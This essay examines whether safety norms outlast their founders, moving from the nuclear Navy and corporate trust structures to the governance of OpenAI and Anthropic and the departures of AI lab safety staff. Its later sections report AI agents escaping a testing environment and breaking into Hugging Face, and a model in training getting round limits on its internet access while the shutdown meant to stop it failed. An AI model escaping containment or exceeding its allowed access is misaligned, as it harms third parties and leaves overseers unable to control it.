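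Naval Reactors records the reason for each technical requirement, one of the practices the board described. A newcomer who thinks a check is pointless can look up why it exists and tell whether a new design has made it obsolete. This practice could solve the problem the rocket company had when all the engineers who understood a valve check had left.

The board's comparison of NASA with the Navy is evidence that Rickover's norms were still visible 21 years after he retired. But the board was looking for good examples to help NASA, so it had little reason to search for the Navy's failures. The two organisations also do different work. Naval crews operate similar reactors every day, whereas NASA had flown the shuttle just over 100 times in 22 years and was still learning how it behaved.

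### False records and exam cheating

In 2007, a routine inspection of the submarine USS Hampton found that sailors had skipped required checks of the reactor water's chemistry and falsified the records. These checks help prevent corrosion, which can take years to do serious damage, so sailors could skip them for weeks without seeing any effect. The Navy said the reactor was not harmed. It first punished six crew members, then removed the captain because it had lost confidence in his ability to command.

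The cheating at a reactor training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, lasted much longer. Senior enlisted sailors qualifying as instructors had been sharing answers to a written exam. Nobody in charge seems to have known until early 2014, when a sailor who was offered the answers reported it. The Navy first suspected up to about 30 people. By August, according to the Associated Press, it had implicated 78, was removing at least 34, and had found that the cheating went back to at least 2007.

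The instructors' cheating was therefore probably under way when the Navy punished the Hampton's crew, and it continued for years afterwards. Inspectors could compare the Hampton's records with what its crew had done, but correct exam answers look the same whether or not someone has cheated, so the programme needed someone willing to speak up, as Alcoa did in Australia.

In both cases the written requirement had survived, but people had stopped meeting it. The Navy then removed trained people even though they were hard to replace. We don't know whether this was a decline from Rickover's time, because sailors may have cheated then too and been even more afraid to admit it.

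### What the two cases can tell us about succession

Alcoa and the nuclear Navy both kept checking on safety after O'Neill and Rickover left. Both also punished people who hid problems and, for a long time, chose successors from inside. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most because the two cases share all three practices.

Alcoa and the nuclear Navy differ in what a careless successor could have done. Belda could probably have stopped reading Alcoa's injury reports or cut back the audits if the board didn't object. A director of Naval Reactors could neglect the job too, but nobody in the Navy could abolish the office or take away its powers without Congress. Two departments must also agree before the director can be removed. A private company, including an AI lab that someone proposes to run like a nuclear plant, doesn't normally have that protection for its head of safety.

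The hazards differ as well. Alcoa had hundreds of injuries a year even after O'Neill, so it could see within months whether safety was getting worse. The Navy has had no reactor accidents to count, so it has had to rely on inspections and on people reporting problems. Like the Navy, an organisation trying to prevent a rare disaster could be wrong about its safety for years without finding out.

People study both cases because they are famous successes, which makes lasting norms look more common than they may be. A company whose safety collapsed quietly after a careful chief executive retired would be much less likely to attract speeches and books. Neither case has a proper control group. Alcoa's injury rate fell faster than the average for American manufacturers, but the average manufacturer didn't have Alcoa's money, technology or low starting rate. NASA is also a poor comparison for the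 Navy, because the two differed in far more than how they replaced their leaders.

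## Can a trust, foundation or charter hold a mission after the founders go?

Congress protected the head of the Navy's reactor programme by passing a law. A company founder can't normally arrange that, but he can influence who will own the shares and who will choose the board after he leaves. If the rocket company's founder wants engineers to keep their right to halt a launch, he has four main devices, which companies often combine.

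| Device | Who holds the power | Who can remove them | What happens when the founder dies, sells or loses his job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | The board, which may weigh a public purpose against profit | Shareholders | The purpose stays in the charter, and the next board decides how much it matters |
| Super-voting founder shares | The founder | Nobody, while he keeps enough of the shares | He keeps his votes if he only loses his job; otherwise it depends on the charter |
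| Controlling foundation | The foundation's board, which usually picks its own successors | Rarely anyone inside the company, though a court or regulator may intervene | The foundation keeps its votes and goes on choosing the company's directors |
| Independent trust or board | Trustees or directors with specified powers | Whoever the agreement names | They stay, unless the owners can change or end their powers |

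All four devices work through the people at the top. A board can dismiss a chief executive who punishes engineers for halting launches, but only if it learns about the punishment.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that neither the statute nor any court has specified how much weight directors must give each. A new board of the rocket company could therefore put profit ahead of safety without changing the charter, even if the previous board had put safety first.

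Shareholders who object have little chance in court. A decision stands if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, and if a sensible person could have approved it. The directors owe no duty to outsiders, so people living under the flight path can't sue them for neglecting the public purpose.

Public benefit corporation status helps a founder who wants to spend money on safety, because investors can't easily stop him, but it gives his successor the same freedom to spend less. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives its legal name as "Anthropic, PBC".

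### Founder shares

*Ousted*, by Aran and Pollman, explains that founders can keep control of a company by holding shares with extra votes, typically ten each. If all other shares carry one vote, a founder needs only a little over 9% of the shares to outvote the other owners. When Google went public in 2004, only 3% of companies going public had such a structure. By 2017–2019, 19% had one that left the founders in control.

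If the board dismisses the founder as chief executive, he can still use his votes to replace the board. But some charters have a sunset clause, which turns his shares into ordinary ones after a set time, or when he dies, leaves or transfers them. Investors may then elect a board that cares less about safety. Without such a clause, an heir may inherit the founder's votes without sharing his reasons for wanting them.

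### Foundations that outlived the founders

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, grew out of two firms that began in the 1920s. The founders are long dead, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation still appoints a majority of the company's directors. According to Fried and Reiter, the foundation's aims are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

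The foundation's control deters takeovers and makes it almost impossible for activist investors to force a change. But the foundation can force one. In autumn 2025, after the company had lost ground in weight-loss drugs, its chairman and six other directors agreed to leave because they differed with the foundation over how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chairman, a former chief executive of the company, became the company's chairman too.

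Many other successful Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, are foundation-owned. Steen Thomsen and his colleagues have found that foundation-owned companies change managers less often and survive longer than others. That may be partly because the companies that founders give to foundations tend to be doing well already. Thomsen and Henry Hansmann also found that Danish foundation-owned firms performed better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers.

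This research is about survival and profit, and Fried and Reiter argue that it should not reassure anyone about AI companies. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs the company's profits to pay for research, so it mostly wants what other investors want. They make the same argument about Hershey, the American chocolate company, where a trust that funds a school holds about 80% of the votes. The trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school.

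Even with a trust in place, the trustees and the public can disagree. In 2002 the Hershey trust's trustees tried to sell the company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them because a sale could harm the town. The trustees dropped the plan, so an outside official had prevented a sale that they were willing to make.

Mission-minded bodies also control Bosch, the German engineering group, and Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, but neither company has outside investors looking for a return. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computers can't easily copy them, because it has to raise money from investors who may lose some of it if the company puts safety first.

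### Ben & Jerry's after its founders sold

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They kept control through special shares after the company went public in 1984, and used it to support causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 the share price was nearly 50% below its peak, and in 2000 the company agreed to a takeover by Unilever, a multinational consumer goods group.

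As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board. Nine of its 11 members were independent directors who chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They had the main responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff.

For two decades the arrangement seemed to work, although the two sides often disagreed in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and, by their account, Unilever agreed to keep the plant open. The mission thus affected an expensive decision eight years after the founders had sold.

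The arrangement broke down over Israel. In May 2021 the board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. In July the company announced that it would not renew the licence of the Israeli businessman who made and sold it there. Israeli law didn't allow him to stop selling in the settlements while continuing to sell in Israel. The Unilever-appointed chief executive added a promise that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board said it had not approved that promise.

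Several American states sold their Unilever shares, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted and also harmed Unilever's investors. They call the danger of doing both "Ben & Jerry's risk".

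Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever in 2022, settled, and sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the charity's trustees had resisted an audit. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit during the dispute. In December 2025, Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum.

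Magnum then changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This removed Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board by January 2026. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors. The former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

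The board's power to choose its own successors had kept it independent for 25 years, but Magnum found another way to remove the directors. The board had also never controlled the staff or the money. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) similarly argues that a separate subsidiary can pursue a social mission more effectively but is exposed to a parent company with different aims.

The case is weaker evidence that the directors had abandoned the founders' mission. Fried and Reiter say a boycott fell outside that mission, since the original priorities were matters such as farming and charity, and the company's articles described the mission as "nonpartisan". But Cohen and Greenfield publicly supported the decision in 2021, so it may have been faithful to the founders' values even though the 2000 agreement hadn't provided for it.

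The damage to Unilever is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter say it lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period, while Gioino puts the fall at $20–26 billion over the following months. Unilever announced disappointing results at about the same time, so the boycott can't account for the whole fall. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

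### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Under an October 2025 restructuring, the foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds OpenAI's models. The foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. Fried and Reiter compared the two bodies' powers, using company charters and public statements from before Anthropic's stock market listing.

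| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Its existing directors | Its existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Company directors it can appoint | All | A majority: four of seven in April 2026 |
| Financial stake in the company | 26%, and more if the company reaches a target value | None |
| What it must pursue | Its mission only | The same balance of mission, profit and other interests as the company |
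| What it can block | Changes of purpose, some major deals, and decisions about safety and security | Much less, though it gets five days' notice of some major deals |
| Who can weaken it | The foundation itself, if two state attorneys general accept the change | A supermajority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent |

Fried and Reiter are inconsistent about whether the trust can veto a change to Anthropic's public purpose. Their text indicates that it can't, but their summary table lists such a veto.

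OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper than that of an ordinary public benefit corporation. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

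If Sam Altman or any other founder left OpenAI, the foundation would still appoint the company's directors, and they would have the same duties. Holders of two thirds of the non-foundation shares can together remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

The foundation's directors may be less independent than the rules suggest. All but one of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, and Gioino says Altman selected the current board. A director who approved a launch plan as a member of the company's board would then have to judge, as a member of the foundation's board, whether it served the mission. The research on Danish firms raises the question of whether more distance between the foundation and the company would help.

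The attorneys general of Delaware and California provide some outside supervision, since they set conditions for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and could intervene if the company broke them. They have already influenced OpenAI, which had planned to end the charity's control but kept it after discussions with their offices. Fried and Reiter doubt that such officials will always have the staff or political support to act. It would also be harder for an attorney general to judge whether a new AI model is safe enough than it was for Pennsylvania's to see that selling Hershey threatened jobs in the town.

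### Anthropic's trust and the investors' kill switch

Anthropic's trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects a majority of directors but doesn't have full control, because some matters need the support of either 61% of the directors or a particular director whom investors appoint. On a board of seven, four votes are only 57%, so the trust's appointees may need another director's support. The company's agreement with its investors, which isn't public, lists these matters.

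Not all of the trust's appointees are outsiders. In April 2026, one of the four was Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, held one of the other three seats.

The biggest difference from OpenAI is what Fried and Reiter call the "kill switch". A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably end its role and remove its directors. Anthropic hadn't disclosed the required majority when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, but the trust's legal advisers said it would rise as the technology became more powerful.

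Fried and Reiter think this makes the arrangement more workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid picking fights like the one at Ben & Jerry's. They doubt that investors would use this power when humanity was at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism. But investors and trustees might disagree about whether humanity was at risk. The engineer at the rocket company needs protection when she has found a hairline crack and nobody is sure whether it is dangerous, since the owners would be unlikely to overrule her if she could prove that the fuel tank would explode.

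### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic filed its plans on 26 October 2026 and listed on 19 November. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the filing gave seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote through a single "Class F" share, held by a company they formed for the purpose. Each had owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic in early 2026, so together they hold their majority of the vote with at most about 14% of the shares. The trust still elects a majority of the board.

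This changes who can use the kill switch. If the Class F share counts in that vote, the other shareholders have only 49.9% and can't reach any majority without the founders. If a two-thirds majority were required, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of everyone else's votes. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

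Gioino's June headline that Wall Street could veto the mission therefore looks premature while the founders are in control. According to thezvi, the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Outside investors might then have a real chance of ending the trust's role, depending on how large a majority they need and what happens to the founders' votes.

Both companies will face pressure from shareholders and creditors for years. Anthropic hoped to raise roughly $100 billion from its listing, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A trustee who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to consider how the company would pay for these leases.

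When Gioino wrote in June, she expected OpenAI to go public as well. Fried told her that if the foundation's powers kept investors from paying a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

### Eric Ries's case for structure

Eric Ries, who wrote the start-up guide *The Lean Startup*, argues in *Incorruptible* (2026) that a founder's good character won't protect a company's mission. An extract, *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech* (Ries, 2026), describes a scientist who wanted to design medicines with AI and feared that someone could use the same technology to make a bioweapon. The people he hoped to hire asked what would happen if investors fired him. He thought he could keep the company safe because he would be chief executive and knew his own values.

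Ries had heard this from many founders. He took the scientist's call outside an event where nearly a thousand people were honouring one of them. Investors had pushed that founder out after years of pressure to put the share price first. Ries told the scientist that the same was on course to happen to him, and they spent the following weeks planning a different structure.

Ries's argument applies to Whole Foods too. According to GeekWire (2026), the grocery chain was profitable every quarter, and its founder, John Mackey, had built it around care for customers and employees. Activist investors still forced its sale to Amazon in 2017 and made $500 million for six months' work. Mackey sees the sale as a personal failure, but Ries thinks almost anyone in Mackey's position would have lost, because the company's ownership gave the investors more power than the founder.

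Ries also advised Anthropic's founders after they left OpenAI. They had already decided on a public benefit corporation, which he told them was "good, but insufficient". They later created the trust. He says research shows that a two-tier structure, in which a separate body checks the company's board, has been the most stable corporate form of the past 150 years.

Ries argues convincingly that good intentions are not enough. The scientist's values would have made no difference once he had lost his job, and his recruits were right to ask about his successor. But the extract doesn't name the scientist or the ousted founder, so nobody can check whether a different structure would have saved them. Ries also has a professional stake in the argument, because he founded a stock exchange meant to encourage long-term thinking.

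His claim about stability has the same gap as the evidence from Novo Nordisk. Foundation-owned companies may last because their guardians and investors both want steady profits. Fried and Reiter could find only three companies with outside investors, self-appointed guardians and a mission that conflicted sharply with the investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three companies are too few to show whether the structure is stable or bound to fail.

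### Guardians who do too little

Fried and Reiter worry mainly that guardians will do too much, but critics more often say they will do too little. Guardians usually have no money to offer the company, which depends on investors for funds, on business partners for computing, and on employees who may own shares. If all of these groups want to release a product, a guardian who objects may have legal power but no practical way to use it.

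The best-known example is OpenAI's board, which had full authority to dismiss Altman and did so in 2023, but took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Fried and Reiter count this as guardians doing too much, because the attempt endangered investors and ended with most of the directors leaving. It also supports the opposite criticism, that guardians do too little, because the board gave way. In either case, formal control of the company wasn't enough without the support of the people who worked there.

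Anthropic's employees matter for the same reason, especially if their votes help decide whether the trust keeps its powers. Those who joined because of its mission might defend the trust. But their shares give them a reason to want the next model released, and new employees may have joined for different reasons. The blueprint studies suggest that hiring could gradually change whether most employees would defend the trust.

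A founder can reduce the pressure on guardians by giving them a clear, limited power. The rocket company's trustees might be afraid to dismiss a chief executive because customers and staff could leave with him. They would find it easier to stop a single launch until someone had inspected the tank. OpenAI's safety committee has this kind of power. Guardians must still be willing to use it when the delay is expensive.

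### The forces that remove powerful founders

Aran and Pollman show that a founder who keeps control himself, rather than relying on guardians who may give way, is less secure than he looks. They describe founders who resigned even though they had enough votes or board seats to resist dismissal.

| Founder | Formal power | What helped push him out |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Neumann, WeWork | A majority of votes | A failed share sale, and loans secured on his own shares |
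| John Foley, Peloton | Nearly 40% of votes; his co-founders had another 18% | A falling share price, an activist investor, and lenders demanding more security |
| Travis Kalanick, Uber | Most of the votes, and the right to appoint directors | Scandals and regulators, followed by investors with 40% of the votes |
| Parker Conrad, Zenefits | Three of the four board seats | Software that helped employees get around licensing rules |

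Foley's case shows how this can happen. He had borrowed against about a fifth of his Peloton shares, and as their price fell, his bank repeatedly asked for more collateral. An activist fund couldn't outvote him and his co-founders, so it tried to persuade him to resign, quoting his remarks about being a poor manager. He stepped down as chief executive in February 2022 and left the board that September. Foley denied that the bank's demands were the main reason.

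Regulators and employees can also make it unpleasant or expensive for a founder to stay. Conrad used his board seats to negotiate a severance payment instead of fighting to keep his job. Aran and Pollman use their cases to show that voting control can fail, but they acknowledge that it is hard to measure how often founders leave this way and that some later return.

Some of these pressures can make a company more careful. Kalanick left after reports that Uber had used software to evade law enforcement, and Zenefits lost a founder who had helped staff get around the rules. But falling profits can also force out a careful founder. If the rocket company's founder halts launches for six months, investors may conclude that he can't meet a schedule. If he has borrowed against his shares, he may then be unable to afford the delay himself.

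### Does founder control only postpone the test?

Founders who hold a majority of votes can protect a mission from a hostile takeover or a few bad quarters, but they can also abandon it. Anthropic's founders and employees, for example, could apparently overrule the company's trust and release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous. Such a trust protects a mission better against a careless successor than against the founders.

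Anthropic's trust is also hard to judge while the founders are still there. If the trustees never disagree with the founders, it may be because they are satisfied with the founders' decisions or because they see no point in resisting. Ben & Jerry's board had to deal with an owner who didn't share the founders' aims, and Anthropic's trust may not be in a similar position until several founders have left.

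Waiting could help if the trustees use the time to learn how the company works and to appoint strong directors. At Alcoa, Paul O'Neill stayed as chairman for 20 months after his successor took over, so the new chief executive didn't have to manage alone straight away. But trustees leave too. Of the trust's five original members, only Neil Buddy Shah was still serving in January 2026. Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was among those who had left. thezvi thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

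If the founders stay for another 15 years, the trustees who inherit their power may never have worked with anyone who helped design the trust. The founders could avoid this by handing over some of their votes on a fixed date while they still work there. They could also agree in advance not to overrule the trust on particular safety decisions. At the rocket company, the founder could let the launch-safety officer stop a launch that he himself wanted, even if the company lost a customer as a result. Staff who had seen the officer overrule the founder would have more reason to expect the same under his successor.

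## What has happened at AI labs when leaders left?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, but he was back in less than a week. This is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a founder leaves a leading AI lab. Several heads of safety have left OpenAI since then, while Altman has stayed. Most of the evidence from AI labs is therefore about safety leaders leaving while a founder remains, which may be quite different from the founder leaving.

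### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board announced on 17 November that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Shibu reports in *Former OpenAI Board Member Reveals Why She Had CEO Sam Altman Fired* that within days, 95% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back, and that the board soon gave in.

The directors had prepared in secret, telling only their lawyers, because they expected Altman to undermine the plan. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and director, had collected seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, shouldn't run the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, he was so afraid of Altman that he sent them as disappearing messages. Given this secrecy, most employees had probably seen none of the evidence when they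 heard the news. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than 12 hours a day on the phone.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over safety. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, says he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also says the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI replied that its own review found the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". But Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, summarising an Atlantic article based on more than 90 interviews, describes Altman as apparently trying to get round safety processes shortly before his dismissal.

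These accounts can be reconciled. The board may have dismissed Altman because it couldn't trust him on several subjects, including safety. Outsiders can't check this against the inquiry's findings because, according to Tech Brew, the inquiry produced no written report.

### Where authority lay

The letter supporting Altman, which 95% of OpenAI's staff signed, may be weaker evidence of charismatic authority than it looks. Toner gave more ordinary explanations (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). She said employees thought the choice was between Altman and the end of the company. They were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and some were afraid he would retaliate if they opposed him.

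An employee who didn't care about Altman could still have had good reasons to sign. If she expected nearly everyone else to leave, staying would mean working at an almost empty company with shares nobody wanted. If Altman returned, he might notice that her name was missing. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had also offered to hire anyone who left, so she risked little by threatening to go. Even Sutskever ended up supporting Altman's return.

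The board had the formal authority, but the staff could make its decision worthless by leaving together. They threatened to do so to keep a founder in his job, but made no such threat six months later when the leaders of a major safety team left. A board that can't remove a founder will also find it hard to make him follow a safety norm he dislikes.

Altman has since said he doesn't think people "should have to trust a single person", in an April 2026 interview quoted in The Western Journal's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*. The New Yorker reported that month that his allies had filled the board. The OpenAI Foundation can still replace the company's directors, but its own directors would have to be willing to challenge Altman, as the board did unsuccessfully in 2023.

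This episode was too short to tell whether people at the company became less careful without Altman. It lasted only a few days, and most of them spent that time negotiating over who would run the company.

### Sutskever, Leike and the promised computing power

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a safety researcher. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power. According to Lawfare, this was a substantial commitment because computing is OpenAI's main expense. Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once.

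Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. That would be at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised, though the figures may not be directly comparable, since the promise covered the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and allowed four years to deliver it.

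Leike said that he had disagreed with the company's leaders for quite some time before he left, and that his team had been short of resources. Someone who compared OpenAI's safety work in early and late 2024 might therefore blame his departure for a decline that began before it and contributed to his decision to leave.

Altman explained the departures differently, telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't match much traditional AI safety work and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He may have preferred a different approach to safety from Leike's. But if a safety team's resources depend on whether the chief executive likes its approach, the team relies on something close to a personal rule.

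Other safety researchers also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained by August. That is a loss of 47% in less than eight months. By comparison, the Silicon Valley companies that Baron and colleagues studied lost an average of 13% of their employees a year. Kokotajlo had resigned that April, so he was estimating partly from outside, and some of the people he no longer counted may have moved to other safety work.

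### Which teams survived their leaders

Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that studied how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. He left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded that team too. Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, then resigned and said his exit had prompted her decision, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*.

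Not every safety team at OpenAI closed when its leader left.

| Who left | When | What OpenAI did with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Leike, Superalignment | May 2024 | Dissolved it |
| Brundage, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Disbanded it |
| Lilian Weng, safety systems | 2024 | Put Johannes Heidecke in charge |
| Heidecke, safety systems | July 2026 | Put Saachi Jain in charge temporarily, under a research executive |

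The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams prepared for systems that didn't exist yet. The safety systems team works on models that OpenAI is about to release, so managers would notice within weeks if its work stopped. The Indian weaving plants likewise kept the practices whose benefits their managers could soon see. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and some members of a closed team may continue the same work elsewhere. Still, researchers preparing for a distant danger have reason to worry if only one senior person defends their team's budget.

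### Heidecke's departure and the new reporting line

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and ran safety systems for less than two years. When he left in July 2026, the company was bringing its safety and research teams together. They now report to Mia Glaese, whose job grew from research and alignment to all of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that a separate head of preparedness kept responsibility for the most severe risks.

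Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He said the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This argument is reasonable, because safety staff who work with the researchers can change how a model is trained, but can do little except object if they first see it two weeks before its release.

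One worry is that Glaese will be responsible both for finishing a model and for saying it isn't ready. NASA's safety staff faced a similar conflict before the Columbia accident. But combining the two jobs isn't always a mistake. The director of Naval Reactors does both, though with legal protection against dismissal. An executive without that protection may find it harder to delay a launch her superiors want.

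In the same month, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. Heidecke's departure doesn't explain this, because people must have designed the agents and their test well before he left. If the safety norm weakened, it probably did so while he was still there.

### Should AI labs run like nuclear plants?

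David Robinson resigned that autumn and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October, arguing that the problem lay in OpenAI's culture. Few people would have known the company's written safety procedures better. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he had also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks.

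He criticised "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures become more dangerous as the systems become more capable. In a recent example he gave, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff. It was also supposed to shut the model down automatically, but didn't.

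Robinson wants AI labs to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him saying that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

The value of extra layers depends on whether they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a lab has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in 1,000 times. Now suppose that in 5% of tests a hurried engineer sets up the system wrongly and disables all three at once. The chance that nothing works becomes

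0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

which is about 50 times higher. This supports Robinson's emphasis on culture, because a third safeguard adds very little if the same rushed team configures all of them. AI agents also raise a difficulty that reactors don't, since an agent that finds a way round one safeguard may be able to use it on the others.

Careful industries have learned from failure too. The Navy created SUBSAFE only after it lost the submarine Thresher. A defender of iterative deployment could say that nobody knows enough about advanced AI to plan for its failures in advance, so developers have to discover them through use. Robinson answers that this works only if people can recover from each failure. He thinks a loss of control over AI might be permanent, and if he is right, a lab can't wait for a disaster before improving its safety practices.

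OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson himself wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices". His complaint is about OpenAI under one of its founders, so we can't learn from it whether the company's culture would become more or less careful under another leader.

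### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Some evidence from the same weeks points the other way. At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Heidecke had left and Jain had been interim head of safety systems for less than three months, but OpenAI still tested the model and acted on a bad result.

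The decision probably hurt OpenAI somewhat, though less than cancelling its only new product would have. According to thezvi in *AI #188*, the company released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and pitched it as nearly as good as Astra at a much lower price.

A safety norm that outlasted Heidecke could explain this, since the testing routines existed before Jain took over. But OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny. It had recently told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised access linked to its systems, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly supported slowing down. Under that scrutiny, even a company with little concern for safety might have hesitated to release a model that had failed its own tests.

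To see how much the circumstances matter, suppose an observer initially thinks OpenAI is equally likely to have a strong norm or to respond mainly to outside pressure. These odds are invented.

| | In a quiet year | In a year like 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shelving the model with a strong norm | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of shelving it without one | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the norm is strong, once OpenAI has shelved it | 90% | 60% |

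The last row is the first figure in each column divided by the sum of the first two. The same decision raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 90% in a quiet year, but only to 60% when almost any company might have made it. The observer would learn more if OpenAI, with a competitor ahead and few people watching, held back a model that had narrowly failed its tests.

Both explanations could be right. The summer's incidents may have led OpenAI to adopt habits that will last for years. But Altman remained chief executive throughout, so the decision is at most evidence that a norm can survive a change of safety leader.

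### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October, days after news of the shelved model, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

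OpenAI denied this. Its research leaders said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

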